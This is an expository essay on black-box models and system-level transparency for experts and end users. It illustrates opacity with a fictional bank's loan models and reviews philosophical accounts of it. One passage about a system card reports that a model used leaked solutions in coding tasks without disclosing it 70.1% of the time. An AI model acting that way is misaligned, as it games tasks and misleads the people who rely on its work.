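# Black-Box Models and System-Level Transparency for Domain Experts and End Users

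## Black-box models and the people who deal with them

In machine learning, a model is a black box to a group of people if they cannot explain how it works as a whole, either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex for them to follow. Banks use such models to estimate whether borrowers will repay, and hospitals use them to help read scans. Engineers were already using the phrase in the 1940s for devices they knew only by their inputs and outputs. The developers of a machine-learning model, by contrast, can usually read every number in it but may still be unable to explain how it works.

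### What a model is and where its numbers come from

A model is a mathematical procedure that turns a description of a case into an output, such as a probability or a label. The items in the description are called input features. For a loan, these might be the applicant's income, debts and missed payments. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how much each feature counts and how it combines with the others. During training, a computer sets the parameters by running the model on past cases with known outcomes, measuring how far its outputs are from those outcomes, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the difference, often over many rounds.

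Developers choose the data, the general form of the model, the measure of error and the method of adjustment, but the training procedure produces the parameter values. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the company's staff design the rules of training, while the specific behaviors emerge from the adjustment of billions of "weights", the usual name for most of a neural network's parameters. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and contrasts them with ordinary software. In his example, a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but nobody wrote the instructions that make a language model produce one word rather than another when it summarizes a financial document.

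A model trained on data can still be simple enough to fit on an index card, so learning from data does not by itself make a model opaque.

### One loan model in three versions

A fictional bank wants to estimate the chance that an applicant named Ana will default, meaning fail to repay. Ana has missed two payments in the past two years and owes 45% of her yearly income. She has an eight-year credit history, three years in her current job and savings worth four months' pay.

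The bank's scorecard has five items:

| Item | Points | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more missed payments in the past two years | 2 | 2 |
| Debts above 40% of yearly income | 1 | 1 |
| Credit history shorter than three years | 1 | 0 |
| Less than one year in current job | 1 | 0 |
| Savings above three months' pay | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 2 |

A formula converts the total into a risk: risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)), where e is about 2.718. Its graph is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The bank can spare its staff the formula by printing the results:

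| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Ana's risk is 27%. Anyone who can add can check this, and can see that with one fewer missed payment her score would have been 0 and her risk 5%.

People made scorecards like this by hand for decades, but an algorithm can also build them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces them back to at least 1928, when the criminologist Ernest Burgess devised one to predict parole violations. Rudin also prints a five-item scorecard for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again, for which a training algorithm picked both the items and the points. The developers require every point value to be a whole number between −10 and 10. The algorithm then looks for the values that minimize the misfit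 between predicted risks and past outcomes plus a fixed penalty for each item on the card. A higher penalty yields a shorter card. If Ana's bank built its scorecard this way, an algorithm decided that missed payments should count for two points, but every employee can still read the result.

The bank's next version is a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees that uses 60 features from the application form and the credit file. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debts exceed 37% of income, in which each answer determines the next question. Every route ends in a "leaf", which gives the share of past borrowers on that route who defaulted. Ana's details follow one route through each tree, and her score is the average of the 500 results. During training, the computer builds each tree from a different random sample of past loans and considers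 only a few randomly chosen features at each branching, so that the trees differ and their errors partly cancel. A tree with 200 leaves contains 199 questions, so the forest contains 99,500, and Ana's application passes through roughly 4,000 of them.

The neural network takes the same 60 features, written as numbers, and sends them through two layers of 200 units each. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final unit combines the second layer's 200 results into one sum, which an S-shaped curve like the scorecard's turns into a probability. This small network has 52,601 parameters. Each unit in its first layer mixes all 60 features, so no single weight has a meaning as plain as "two points for missed payments".

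In all three versions, every step is arithmetic that a patient person could check. The versions differ in how many steps they have and how much each step's effect depends on the others.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read directly, uses "black box" for both a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend" and a function that is proprietary. A loan model can be one without being the other. If the bank keeps its scorecard secret, Ana faces a black box, but showing her a single sheet of paper would solve the problem. Even if the bank published all 99,500 questions in its forest, Ana would still have no account of how they together turn an applicant into a score, and her loan officer probably wouldn't either.

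Rudin's real example of a secret but fairly simple model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company released it. Rudin also calls the tool overly complicated, because it uses more than 130 factors, and typing errors in such a long survey sometimes change the outcome of a bail hearing. Rudin probably means that the model has a simple form but the survey is laborious to fill in.

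Researchers studying a complicated but public model at least know which features it uses and what form it has, and can study it piece by piece. They may not even be able to run test cases on a proprietary model. Rudin points out that complexity and secrecy can also reinforce each other. Outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very short formula, so a company whose business is selling predictions has a reason to make its model complicated.

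Rudin's phrase "any human" overlooks the common case where one person easily follows a model that another cannot. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) addresses this case by identifying three sources of opacity. Companies and institutions deliberately keep systems secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read code or mathematics. And learned models combine so many features and parameters that even people with that skill cannot follow them. Ana may not understand the exponent in the scorecard's formula, but she could learn it in half an hour. In the same time she could learn how one tree in the forest works, but she would still have the other 499 to learn.

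Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, extend lists like Burrell's to eight sources. Their additions include lost knowledge, as when the last programmers of an old language retire, and dependence on colleagues whose work one cannot assess. They treat opacity as a barrier to understanding that can lie partly in the system and partly in the person, whereas the philosopher Paul Humphreys had defined it relative to the person alone. The order in which they suggest investigating opacity is more useful than the longer list. They first ask whether somebody is hiding the system and, if nobody is, whether the relevant experts understand it. If the experts do, as with the scorecard, a layperson's difficulty comes from missing skill, knowledge or tools. If they do not, the likely causes are complexity, a way of representing information that is foreign to people,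 or a division of labor so fine that no one expert understands the whole system.

Mann and colleagues suggest countering deliberate concealment with legislation, open-source software, reverse engineering and even whistle-blowing. These measures expose a model but don't make a forest of 500 decision trees easier to follow. The discussion below concerns complexity and skill rather than secrecy.

### Six roles around one model

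If opacity depends partly on the person, it matters who the people are. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort them by what they do with a system, and one of their worked cases happens to be a loan application. Their six roles fit Ana's bank with little change:

| Role | What these people do | At Ana's bank | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Own, design or build the system | The bank, or a firm it hired | How to make the system perform better |
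| Operators | Enter data and receive the outputs | Customer-facing staff | Whether they are entering the right data, and what to pass on |
| Executors | Make decisions informed by the outputs | Senior staff who set the lending rules | Whether a decision is a good one |
| Decision subjects | Live with the decision | Ana | Why it went this way, and how to challenge or change it |
| Data subjects | Have their personal data in the training set | Past applicants | How their data affect the outputs, and what deleting them would do |
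| Examiners | Audit or investigate the system | Regulators and ombudsman staff | What the system did in past cases, and what it would do in others |

Tomsett and colleagues count loan officers like the one across the desk from Ana as operators, even though the officer seems to be making the decision, because senior staff have already settled what happens at each score. The roles also help show conflicts of interest. Ana would like to know what she could change to lower her risk score, but the bank may worry that an applicant who understood the model that well could game it.

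One person can hold several roles. A driver who plans a route on a phone is operator, executor and decision subject. Assigning roles is harder in medicine, and Tomsett and colleagues report that they argued about it. The doctor acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, but the patient accepts or refuses it, so the paper lists both as executors.

### Domain experts, machine-learning experts and end users

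A doctor and a patient can share a role, but Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that the two probably need different explanations because they differ in medical knowledge. Roles also shift as people change jobs and get used to the models they work with. Suresh and colleagues instead describe people by what they know, and separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the data domain, the subject that the data are about. They include knowledge gained outside formal training, such as what a patient learns from years of living with a disease. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar distinction, with separate entries for knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI.

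From here on, three terms based on this separation have fixed meanings. A domain expert, such as a cardiologist or credit officer, has expert knowledge of the subject to which people apply the model but may know nothing about machine learning. A machine-learning expert can build, inspect and test models but may know little about cardiology or lending. An end user is an ordinary person who uses a system or its results without expertise in either the subject or machine learning.

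These labels describe a person's relation to a particular model, so they can change from one model to the next. The cardiologist who applies for a mortgage has no expertise relevant to the bank's random forest. Ana, as a decision subject, may never use the bank's system. She most likely knows about as much as an end user would, but if she works as a credit officer at another bank, she is both a domain expert and a decision subject.

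Many papers use "end user" differently from the definitions above. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper by Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues from the Vector Institute in Toronto, opens its advice on the subject with "End users, whether clinicians, loan officers, or other domain experts", although the definitions above exclude these people. Suresh and colleagues had already complained that the label can cover doctors, patients and other medical staff, although these groups need different things from a model.

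Evidence about "users" is easy to misread because it may come entirely from physicians. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) covers 82 studies that tested explanations of medical AI on people. In 75 of them, the participants were mainly people with formal medical knowledge, including medical students. Only three studies looked at how people who had experienced the health condition in question dealt with the explanations. The review therefore has little evidence about patients, partly because it excluded 18 papers whose participants had no knowledge relevant to the task. It identified only nine of 116 participant groups as knowing both the medical domain and machine learning, but the true number may be higher because the original studies didn't record what most groups knew about machine learning.

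## Explaining a whole system rather than one of its outputs

A loan officer might want to know why a random forest gave an applicant, Ana, her score, or how it scores applicants in general. A single-output explanation only has to explain Ana's score. A system-level explanation describes how the model turns any input into an output, so it has to cover applicants the model hasn't scored yet.

Anyone with such an account can look at a new application and say roughly what score to expect and which changes would move it, without running the model. With the scorecard, for example, they can see that an applicant reaches a 50% risk only with a total of at least 3, which requires missed payments plus at least one other mark, or all three of the other marks. A model has system-level transparency for a group of people if they can obtain and understand an account like this.

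Florian Ostmann and Cosmina Dorobantu, in *AI in Financial Services* (2021), use "system transparency" in much the same sense, for access to information about a system's logic. PyKale's *System transparency*, a course text that follows their report, divides that logic into three questions. Which input variables does the system use? How does it transform them into results? And what input values would produce a particular result? The text's example is a credit score y that depends only on weekly income x, in pounds:

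y = 200 + 0.5x

Experts can answer all three questions from the formula. Income is the only input, each extra pound adds half a point, and a score of 600 requires an income of (600 − 200) / 0.5 = £800 a week. PyKale notes that with complex models, experts can usually still list the inputs but may not be able to work out the other two answers from the formula.

A good track record is also easy to mistake for an explanation. Checking the forest against 10,000 past loans gives the bank a useful measure of how often the forest is right. The check doesn't show which rules the forest uses, because two models with quite different rules could both pass it.

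### Creel's three forms of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and asks what can remain opaque even to the skilled people who build and use a system. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency a system can lack, which she calls functional, structural and run transparency.

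Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system follows, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. For the scorecard, the rules are to add up the points and look up the total. Creel's example of a system that may lack it is a program produced by genetic programming. The computer assembles programs from a large pool of fragments and runs them on a task. It keeps the ones that perform best, swaps pieces between them, makes random changes and repeats the process. The programmers know this procedure and the general class of program it yields, but the winning program may be so long and unintuitive that they can't say what rules it follows.

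Creel notes in a footnote that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that does the training and one that the training produces, and that computer scientists seek transparency about both. Only an account of the second, the trained model, is a system-level explanation. The bank's developers could describe in a paragraph how the computer grew the 500 trees and still not know what the trees do together.

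Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. It requires understanding how the code as written produces the result, which takes more than being able to read the code. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same mathematical function with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. The results differed, and the comparison exposed coding errors, including inaccurate integration, that cosmologists had not known about. They knew which function they wanted but not how the packages were computing it.

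Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel's hardware example is a telescope that hangs from a balloon to measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays hit the electronics and flip bits, which corrupts the data, and studying the algorithm or the code won't reveal the corruption. Bad data can cause a similarly hidden error at Ana's bank. If a clerk files another customer's missed payments under Ana's name, the scorecard and its code will show no errors, but Ana's risk will come out at 27% when it should be 5%.

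Creel argues that a person can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. Programmers can write one algorithm in many languages and with many arrangements of parts, so knowing the algorithm doesn't reveal how a given program is put together. Someone can always trace the steps a program executes, so if tracing were enough to learn the algorithm, every program would be functionally transparent, and many plainly aren't. Creel therefore rejects Paul Humphreys's expectation that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also reveal the explicit algorithm. The balloon telescope shows that someone could know both the algorithm and the code and still not know what went wrong when the program ran.

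The argument is sound, though Creel grants that work on one form of transparency sometimes improves another. It's also not always obvious which form a finding belongs to. Google researchers generated images that an image-recognition network scored as increasingly like a dumbbell, and found arms attached to the weights. Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed that the training photographs mostly showed someone holding the dumbbells. But the finding also shows what the trained network responds to, which seems to provide some functional transparency.

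Functional transparency of the trained model matters most for a system-level explanation. People also need some structural knowledge to be sure that the code follows the rules they have in mind.

### Lipton's three levels

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton had earlier divided transparency by whether a person understands the entire model, its individual components, or the training algorithm.

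An entire model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation needed for a prediction in a reasonable time. Ana's scorecard meets this standard because a person can work through it in under a minute. Lipton does not attribute simulatability to whole families of models, though people often make this kind of generalization when they call decision trees interpretable and neural networks opaque. A deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many features could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

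Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A question in a medical decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, which any doctor understands. The bank's forest largely meets this standard, because a loan officer can make sense of nearly every one of its 99,500 questions. The officer still can't explain the forest as a whole, so decomposability falls well short of system-level transparency. Lipton also warns that the individual parts can be misleading. A linear model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated, so a model with no information about their risk links vaccination to more flu.

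Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe what we know about a model's training method. Training a linear model will provably converge on a unique solution, even on previously unseen data, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep learning. Creel sometimes uses the same term for a different concept, which she also calls functional transparency.

Creel objects to simulatability because being able to step through one calculation doesn't make the whole model transparent. A program might have one path that anyone can follow, such as the one where a faulty input immediately triggers an error message, while its other paths are too hard to follow. Whether the program counted as transparent would then depend on its simplest path. Lipton could reply that a person must be able to step through every path. Creel answers that there may be infinitely many possible inputs, and that nobody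 could know they had covered every path without a map of the program's parts and how they interact. Anyone with such a map, on Creel's view, would already have the more useful kind of knowledge.

The objection works against the step-by-step definition. It is weaker against Lipton's stricter wording, which says a person must "contemplate the entire model at once", and Creel acknowledges that this is a different notion. Lipton had also observed that the total size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the length of any one path through it, so simulatability may need two versions, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction.

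### A tree with a million end points

In a full decision tree of depth 20, each route to an output passes through 20 yes-no questions, but the whole tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^19 = 1,048,575 questions. The number of routes doubles at each level, so the tree has 2^20 = 1,048,576 end points.

If a careful reader needs ten seconds per question, checking one applicant's result means reading 20 questions, which takes a little over three minutes and covers about one question in 52,000. Reading every question once would take 121 days without sleep, and following every route from the top would take more than six and a half years. An extra level would add ten seconds to the single check and double the number of routes.

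Even a tree this large could be easy to explain if it followed a simple rule. For example, it might ask the same question everywhere on a given level and refuse a loan whenever at least 12 of the 20 answers are yes. That rule would explain all of its more than one million end points. But a computer that grows a tree from data chooses the questions separately on each branch, so the tree is unlikely to follow such a simple rule. Without one, the tree as a whole is hard to understand even though each path is easy to follow.

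*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a model globally interpretable if people can follow the reasoning that leads to all its possible outcomes, and locally interpretable if they can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. It also separates the problem of explaining a model from the problem of explaining an outcome, and gives a path through a decision tree as an example of an outcome explanation. The 20 answers that lead to Ana's result are therefore a complete and perfectly faithful explanation of that result, but they explain almost nothing about the tree. Popular tools such as LIME have the same limit, because they explain one output at a time.

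A model explanation, as Guidotti and colleagues use the term, often explains a substitute for the model. Their formal definition starts from a black box and a set of data, and requires a second model that mimics the black box and whose logic people can read. They measure the match by "fidelity", which is scored like accuracy but with the black box's outputs in place of the true answers. If a small tree agrees with the bank's forest on 950 of 1,000 applicants, its fidelity on that sample is 95%, whether or not either model is right about who will repay. The bank could then explain the small tree completely, but that explanation would be wrong about the forest's output for 50 applicants, and the two models might agree on the other 950 for different reasons. So a substitute can count as a system-level explanation only to the extent that it is faithful to the black box, and agreement on a sample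 is limited evidence of that.

### A climate model full of local fixes

Climate models are a useful test of the definition because people, not a training procedure, wrote most of what is in them. A general circulation model simulates the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land with equations from physics. *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (Yale Climate Connections, 2025) reports that such models have more than a million lines of code and that no individual scientist fully understands one. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) puts the figure at several million.

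Climate modelers can describe the physics their model is based on, but its code also contains kludges. These are local software fixes that programmers add because they make the model work, without a theoretical reason for them. Creel points out that a climate model may appear to have a tidy high-level algorithm while its kludges change what the algorithm actually is. The textbook physics is then only an approximate explanation of the whole system, because the model that runs differs from the one the scientists meant to build.

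In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that this kind of complexity makes it impossible, or nearly so, to say how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures, an ability they call "analytic understanding." O'Loughlin explains their reasoning in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023). The sub-models interact while the simulation runs, so the output isn't a combination of separate results that scientists could inspect one by one. Programmers also fit each new part to the existing ones, often with kludges that become hard to remove because later parts depend on them. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022), Lenhard extends the worry from climate models to complex simulations generally.

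O'Loughlin replies that scientists do trace errors to particular parts. When new emissions data made one model's surface temperatures too high, staff at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and identified its cloud-producing components as the main cause. O'Loughlin concedes that Lenhard and Winsberg could still ask how much of the error came from the clouds alone. But if they always asked that, no successful diagnosis could count against their view, even though they treat the historical record as evidence.

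O'Loughlin has the stronger argument about diagnosis. Still, the scientists in this episode had good partial knowledge and a model they could experiment on, not a system-level explanation. With one, they could probably have foreseen that the new data would overheat the model, or at least have found the reason in far fewer than 300 runs.

### A neural network with published weights

Suppose Ana's bank publishes all 52,601 parameters of its neural network. Anyone with her application and a calculator could then reproduce her score, but it would take up to 52,200 multiplications. At ten seconds each, that is 145 hours, or about 18 working days. There is no shortcut like the tree's 20 questions, because nearly every parameter can affect every applicant's score. After finishing, the person would know Ana's score but have very little idea what the next applicant's would be.

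Creel draws the same conclusion about image networks. People who have the weights can in principle trace every unit's response, and in that sense they know how the code carries out the algorithm. But they can't say why the network classified an image correctly or how much each unit contributed, so they lack functional transparency. A map of the components helps with ordinary software but doesn't help much here, because the units are tiny, simple and numerous. A diagram of the bank's network would look the same if the bank had trained it to predict house prices.

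By contrast, in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) call a neural network's model transparent because people can write down its structure and input-output relation in mathematical terms. They find its design less transparent, since developers often choose the number and size of layers by rule of thumb, and also its training, which doesn't easily arrive at the same solution twice. They don't really disagree with Creel about what anyone knows, but a reader who sees neural networks called transparent needs to check whether the claim means more than that the formula exists.

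### System cards and the product around the model

"System-level" can also refer to a whole product, of which the model is only one part. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022), a proposal from Meta, Procope, Cheema and colleagues use the phrase for a kind of documentation they call system cards. A service that ranks posts, for example, may combine several models with ordinary software and human reviewers. The proposed card opens with a short description and a diagram of how these components fit together. It links to a "model card" for each model, a short document about its intended use, data and test results. The card can also include a walkthrough of one example input, which readers might be able to alter to see how the response changes. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, Meta says it hopes both experts and nonexperts will understand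 the cards.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) endorses the argument that risk arises along the whole chain from data to model to product, so a company that builds someone else's model into its own service needs documentation of the product as well as a model card. Much of this documentation would fall under what Ostmann and Dorobantu call "process transparency", meaning information about how people designed, developed and deployed a system.

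Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and most of those pages cover tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards, honesty, and performance at various kinds of work. It describes the training data briefly, as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the successor's card, which has several of the same main sections.

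The September card reports, for instance, that in coding tasks whose solution had leaked into the files, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. This figure is useful to anyone who plans to rely on the model's code, but it measures behavior, and the card doesn't explain the computation that produces that behavior. About four pages of the card cover the model's internal activity, which Anthropic studied with a tool that translates it into words. Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so even these pages cover only selected cases.

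The same is true of simpler products. If Ana's bank published a system card for its forest, she might learn where the training data came from, how often the forest makes mistakes and who reviews its refusals, but she still couldn't work out how it scores people. A walkthrough of a sample application wouldn't show her either, because it follows only one path, which is Creel's objection to simulatability. System cards also leave out most of what Creel calls run transparency. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) notes that model cards and similar documents mainly describe how developers configured a system, and don't record what happened to individual pieces of data as they passed through it.

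Documentation can, however, answer questions that an explanation of the model could not. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the later pair as one underlying model too. Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards. Fable has separate classifiers that screen for risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and these can block a conversation or hand it to a less capable model. A biologist whose question Fable blocks and Mythos answers would find the reason in the system card, not in the shared weights.

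## Why the same model can be opaque to one person and clear to another

The definition of opacity that philosophers cite most often comes from work on computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) Under this definition, whether the model at Ana's bank is opaque depends on the person and the time.

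A model's opacity to a person can change over time because people learn and forget, and because models change. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss users who know a system well until its owner updates it. Suppose a credit officer has worked with the bank's random forest for two years and has learned roughly which applicants it scores too harshly. The bank then retrains the forest on newer loans, and an application that scored 22% in May scores 35% in June. The officer's experience now fits a model the bank no longer uses, and nothing on the screen shows this. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for notifying users of changes that affect how far they should rely on the system, since announcing every change would swamp them with trivial notices.

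### Which elements are relevant

Humphreys says that what counts as a relevant element depends on the kind of process, and compares this to mathematical proof. One reader may see a step as part of the justification for a theorem, while another may find it trivial enough to leave out.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies the definition to machine learning and makes it more specific. An element might be one step in turning an input into an output. It is relevant to a person who knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the final output. Taken literally, this would mean that no model is opaque to anyone, since an element would become relevant only once the person knew it. Zednik presumably means elements that the person could cite if they knew them.

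Several kinds of element explain the 27% risk that Ana got from the scorecard. Her two missed payments earned two points. The computer stored her total as the binary number 10, represented by voltages in a memory chip. And borrowers who have recently missed payments are more likely to miss others. Zednik counts physical, mathematical and reason-based explanations as equally legitimate, but doesn't expect them to be equally useful to everyone. A technician with a faulty chip needs to know about the voltages, while Ana needs to know about her missed payments.

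*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) argues that the definition is still too vague because it doesn't settle how large an element is. In Beisbart's view, a computation described in a few large steps may be easy to know. One described in very many tiny steps is impossible to know in full, but then it's doubtful that every step is relevant. For example, the whole computation of the bank's forest can be described in a sentence any loan officer can learn: each of 500 trees gives a default rate, and the computer averages them. The forest is transparent if those steps are the relevant elements, but opaque to everyone if the relevant elements are all 99,500 questions, many of which may hardly affect any score.

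For system-level transparency, the relevant elements are whatever a person would need to know to predict roughly how the model will score new applicants. The sentence about averaging doesn't help with that prediction, and the full list of questions would be unnecessary if someone found a shorter description that did.

### Four questions about a loan model

Zednik builds a framework on this definition, starting from Tomsett and colleagues' six roles. Each role has a job that requires some knowledge of the system. A bank teller who types a date of birth in the wrong order will get a meaningless score. A back-office employee who doesn't know that a score of 0.794 means high risk can't decide on the loan. A regulator who can't tell whether the model associates foreign birthplaces with high risk will miss possible discrimination, and an engineer who doesn't know the model's internal variables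 will struggle to correct it. Because each of them lacks different knowledge, Zednik suggests speaking of "many Black Box Problems".

Zednik sorts these needs into types of question by borrowing from David Marr, whose 1982 book on vision distinguished three levels at which scientists can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does and why. Explaining what it does means describing which outputs go with which inputs, while explaining why means identifying the regularity in the outside world that the system has picked up. The algorithmic level covers how the system gets from input to output, which is explained by describing the states in between. The implementational level covers where in the hardware all this happens.

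An old and probably untrue story shows the difference between knowing what a model does and knowing why. A neural network learned to tell photographs of friendly tanks from photographs of enemy tanks. The friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network was sorting the pictures by weather. Someone who saw only the label each picture received would know what the network did but not why.

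Zednik then matches questions to roles. Operators such as tellers mostly ask "what". Applicants, regulators and the staff who decide on loans ask "why", and developers ask "how" and "where". The match is loose, since people other than developers may also ask "where". An applicant may want to know which country the bank stores her data in, and a crash investigator may need to find the chip that holds a self-driving car's last readings.

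Ana wants to know why, and the answer is about money. Her debts equal 45% of her yearly income, and people with debts above 40% default more often. She doesn't need to know the name of the debt variable or its rescaled value. A developer who wants to correct the network's scores does need that kind of detail. Zednik imagines a loan model that has formed an internal category resembling "foolhardy" from a complicated mix of inputs. A past victim of a Ponzi scheme might fall into this category even if bank staff see nothing unusual about them. To change how the model treats such people, the developer has to find the category and learn how it affects the score.

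Zednik describes answering "why" questions as "looking out" at the environment rather than "looking inside" the system. This describes the answer Ana needs, but it understates the work required to find it. Many things predict default, and Ana wants to know which of them this model used. Nobody could have solved the tank puzzle by studying only tanks and weather. Someone has to inspect or test the model first, even if the answer they give Ana mentions only debts and income.

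Ana may also want more than the regularity. Müller (2025) says in *Deep opacity and AI* that people who ask why a bank turned them down want a justification as well as a cause. If foreign-born customers had defaulted more often in the bank's past data, that would answer Zednik's "why" question about a model that penalized them, but it wouldn't justify the penalty.

The framework assumes that people can put their question into words. Demichelis (2024) takes the title *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* from a question schoolteachers ask, and remarks that a pupil must already understand a little to answer it. Zednik also sets aside differences between people in the same role, though an applicant who is a statistician will ask different questions from Ana's.

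### Three people and three versions of the model

The table compares a machine-learning expert with no special knowledge of lending, a credit officer with no special knowledge of machine learning, and Ana. In this comparison, the bank lets all three see everything.

| Version | Machine-learning expert | Credit officer | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Understands the whole card and how an algorithm could choose the points. Missing: whether the items make sense in lending. | Understands the whole card and why each item bears on repayment. Missing: how the algorithm chose the points. | Understands her total and what would change it. Missing: how the bank got the points and whether they are sound. |
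| Random forest | Understands how the trees grew and why averaging helps. Missing: what the 500 trees do together. | Understands nearly every question in the trees. Missing: how the answers combine. | Understands a single route, if someone reads it to her. Missing: which features mattered most to her score. |
| Neural network | Understands every calculation. Missing: what the units respond to. | Understands the 60 inputs and the final risk. Missing: everything in between. | Understands her own details and the result. Missing: how one led to the other. |

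A simple test is to ask all three what would happen to Ana's risk if she cut her debts from 45% of her income to 35%. With the scorecard, each of them can work out that she would lose a point and her risk would fall from 27% to 12%. With the forest or the network, none of them can work out the answer from their understanding of the model. The machine-learning expert can change the number and rerun the model to get Ana's exact new score in a second, but would have to do the same for the next applicant. The credit officer will guess that the risk falls, and will probably be right. But the officer is relying on knowledge of borrowers, and would guess the same about a model they had never seen.

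Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, distinguishes between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing how it relates to the part of the world it is meant to describe. Either can make a model opaque, and people can have one kind of knowledge without the other. The expert knows more about how the network operates, while the officer knows more about what its inputs and outputs mean. Even with the scorecard, where both understand the whole model, the officer might notice that an applicant could earn the savings point by borrowing from a relative for a week.

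Bringing the two together would help, but it wouldn't give them a system-level explanation of the network. Greif compares the basic operations of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing individually, and contrasts them with brush strokes, each of which may depict something. The network's multiplications are like letters in this sense, because every neural network uses the same ones. Greif concludes that some opacity comes with computation as such, however simple the model. This is hard to accept in general, because the scorecard's additions are just as universal, yet people understand it because every number has a label they recognize. Greif allows that people can sometimes resolve this kind of opacity with interpretations from outside the computation, and the labels seem to be an easy case of that.

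More time with the numbers wouldn't be enough to understand the model either. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows the result of every step in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still not see which earlier values made a later one high, or what would have happened had one step gone wrong. So Susan could satisfy Humphreys's definition of transparency without understanding the process, at least if the relevant elements of the process are the individual computations. Beisbart therefore wants a definition of opacity to mention understanding as well as knowledge.

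### Is any model a black box in itself?

These comparisons support an argument that no model is a black box in itself:

1. A model is a black box to a group of people if they cannot explain how it works as a whole.
2. What people can explain depends on their knowledge, their skills, their time and the kinds of fact they can use in an explanation.
3. These things vary between groups, and within one group over time, while the model stays the same.
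4. So one model can be a black box to one group and not to another.
5. A feature that the model had by itself, such as its number of parameters, could not vary in this way.
6. So being a black box is a relation between a model and a group of people.

The scorecard's formula is an example of step 4, since it is opaque to people who have never learned about exponents and clear to those who have. The argument depends mainly on its first premise, because anyone who accepts it has already agreed that "black box" means "black box to somebody". The other steps show why it is risky not to say who that is. The argument doesn't show that a model's construction is unimportant, since a lesson on exponents wouldn't help people understand the forest.

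One objection, which Beisbart raises against Humphreys, is that this makes opacity merely subjective, "a matter of arbitrary interests". If relevance depends on a person's purposes, the bank could apparently make its forest transparent by hiring people who don't care how it works.

But a person's purposes determine only which question they ask, not whether they can answer it. If the question is how the forest as a whole turns applications into scores, the bank could test the officer's understanding by asking them to predict the forest's scores for 50 new applicants. Whether the forest is opaque depends on the person, but an officer who doesn't understand it can't make it clear by not caring how it works.

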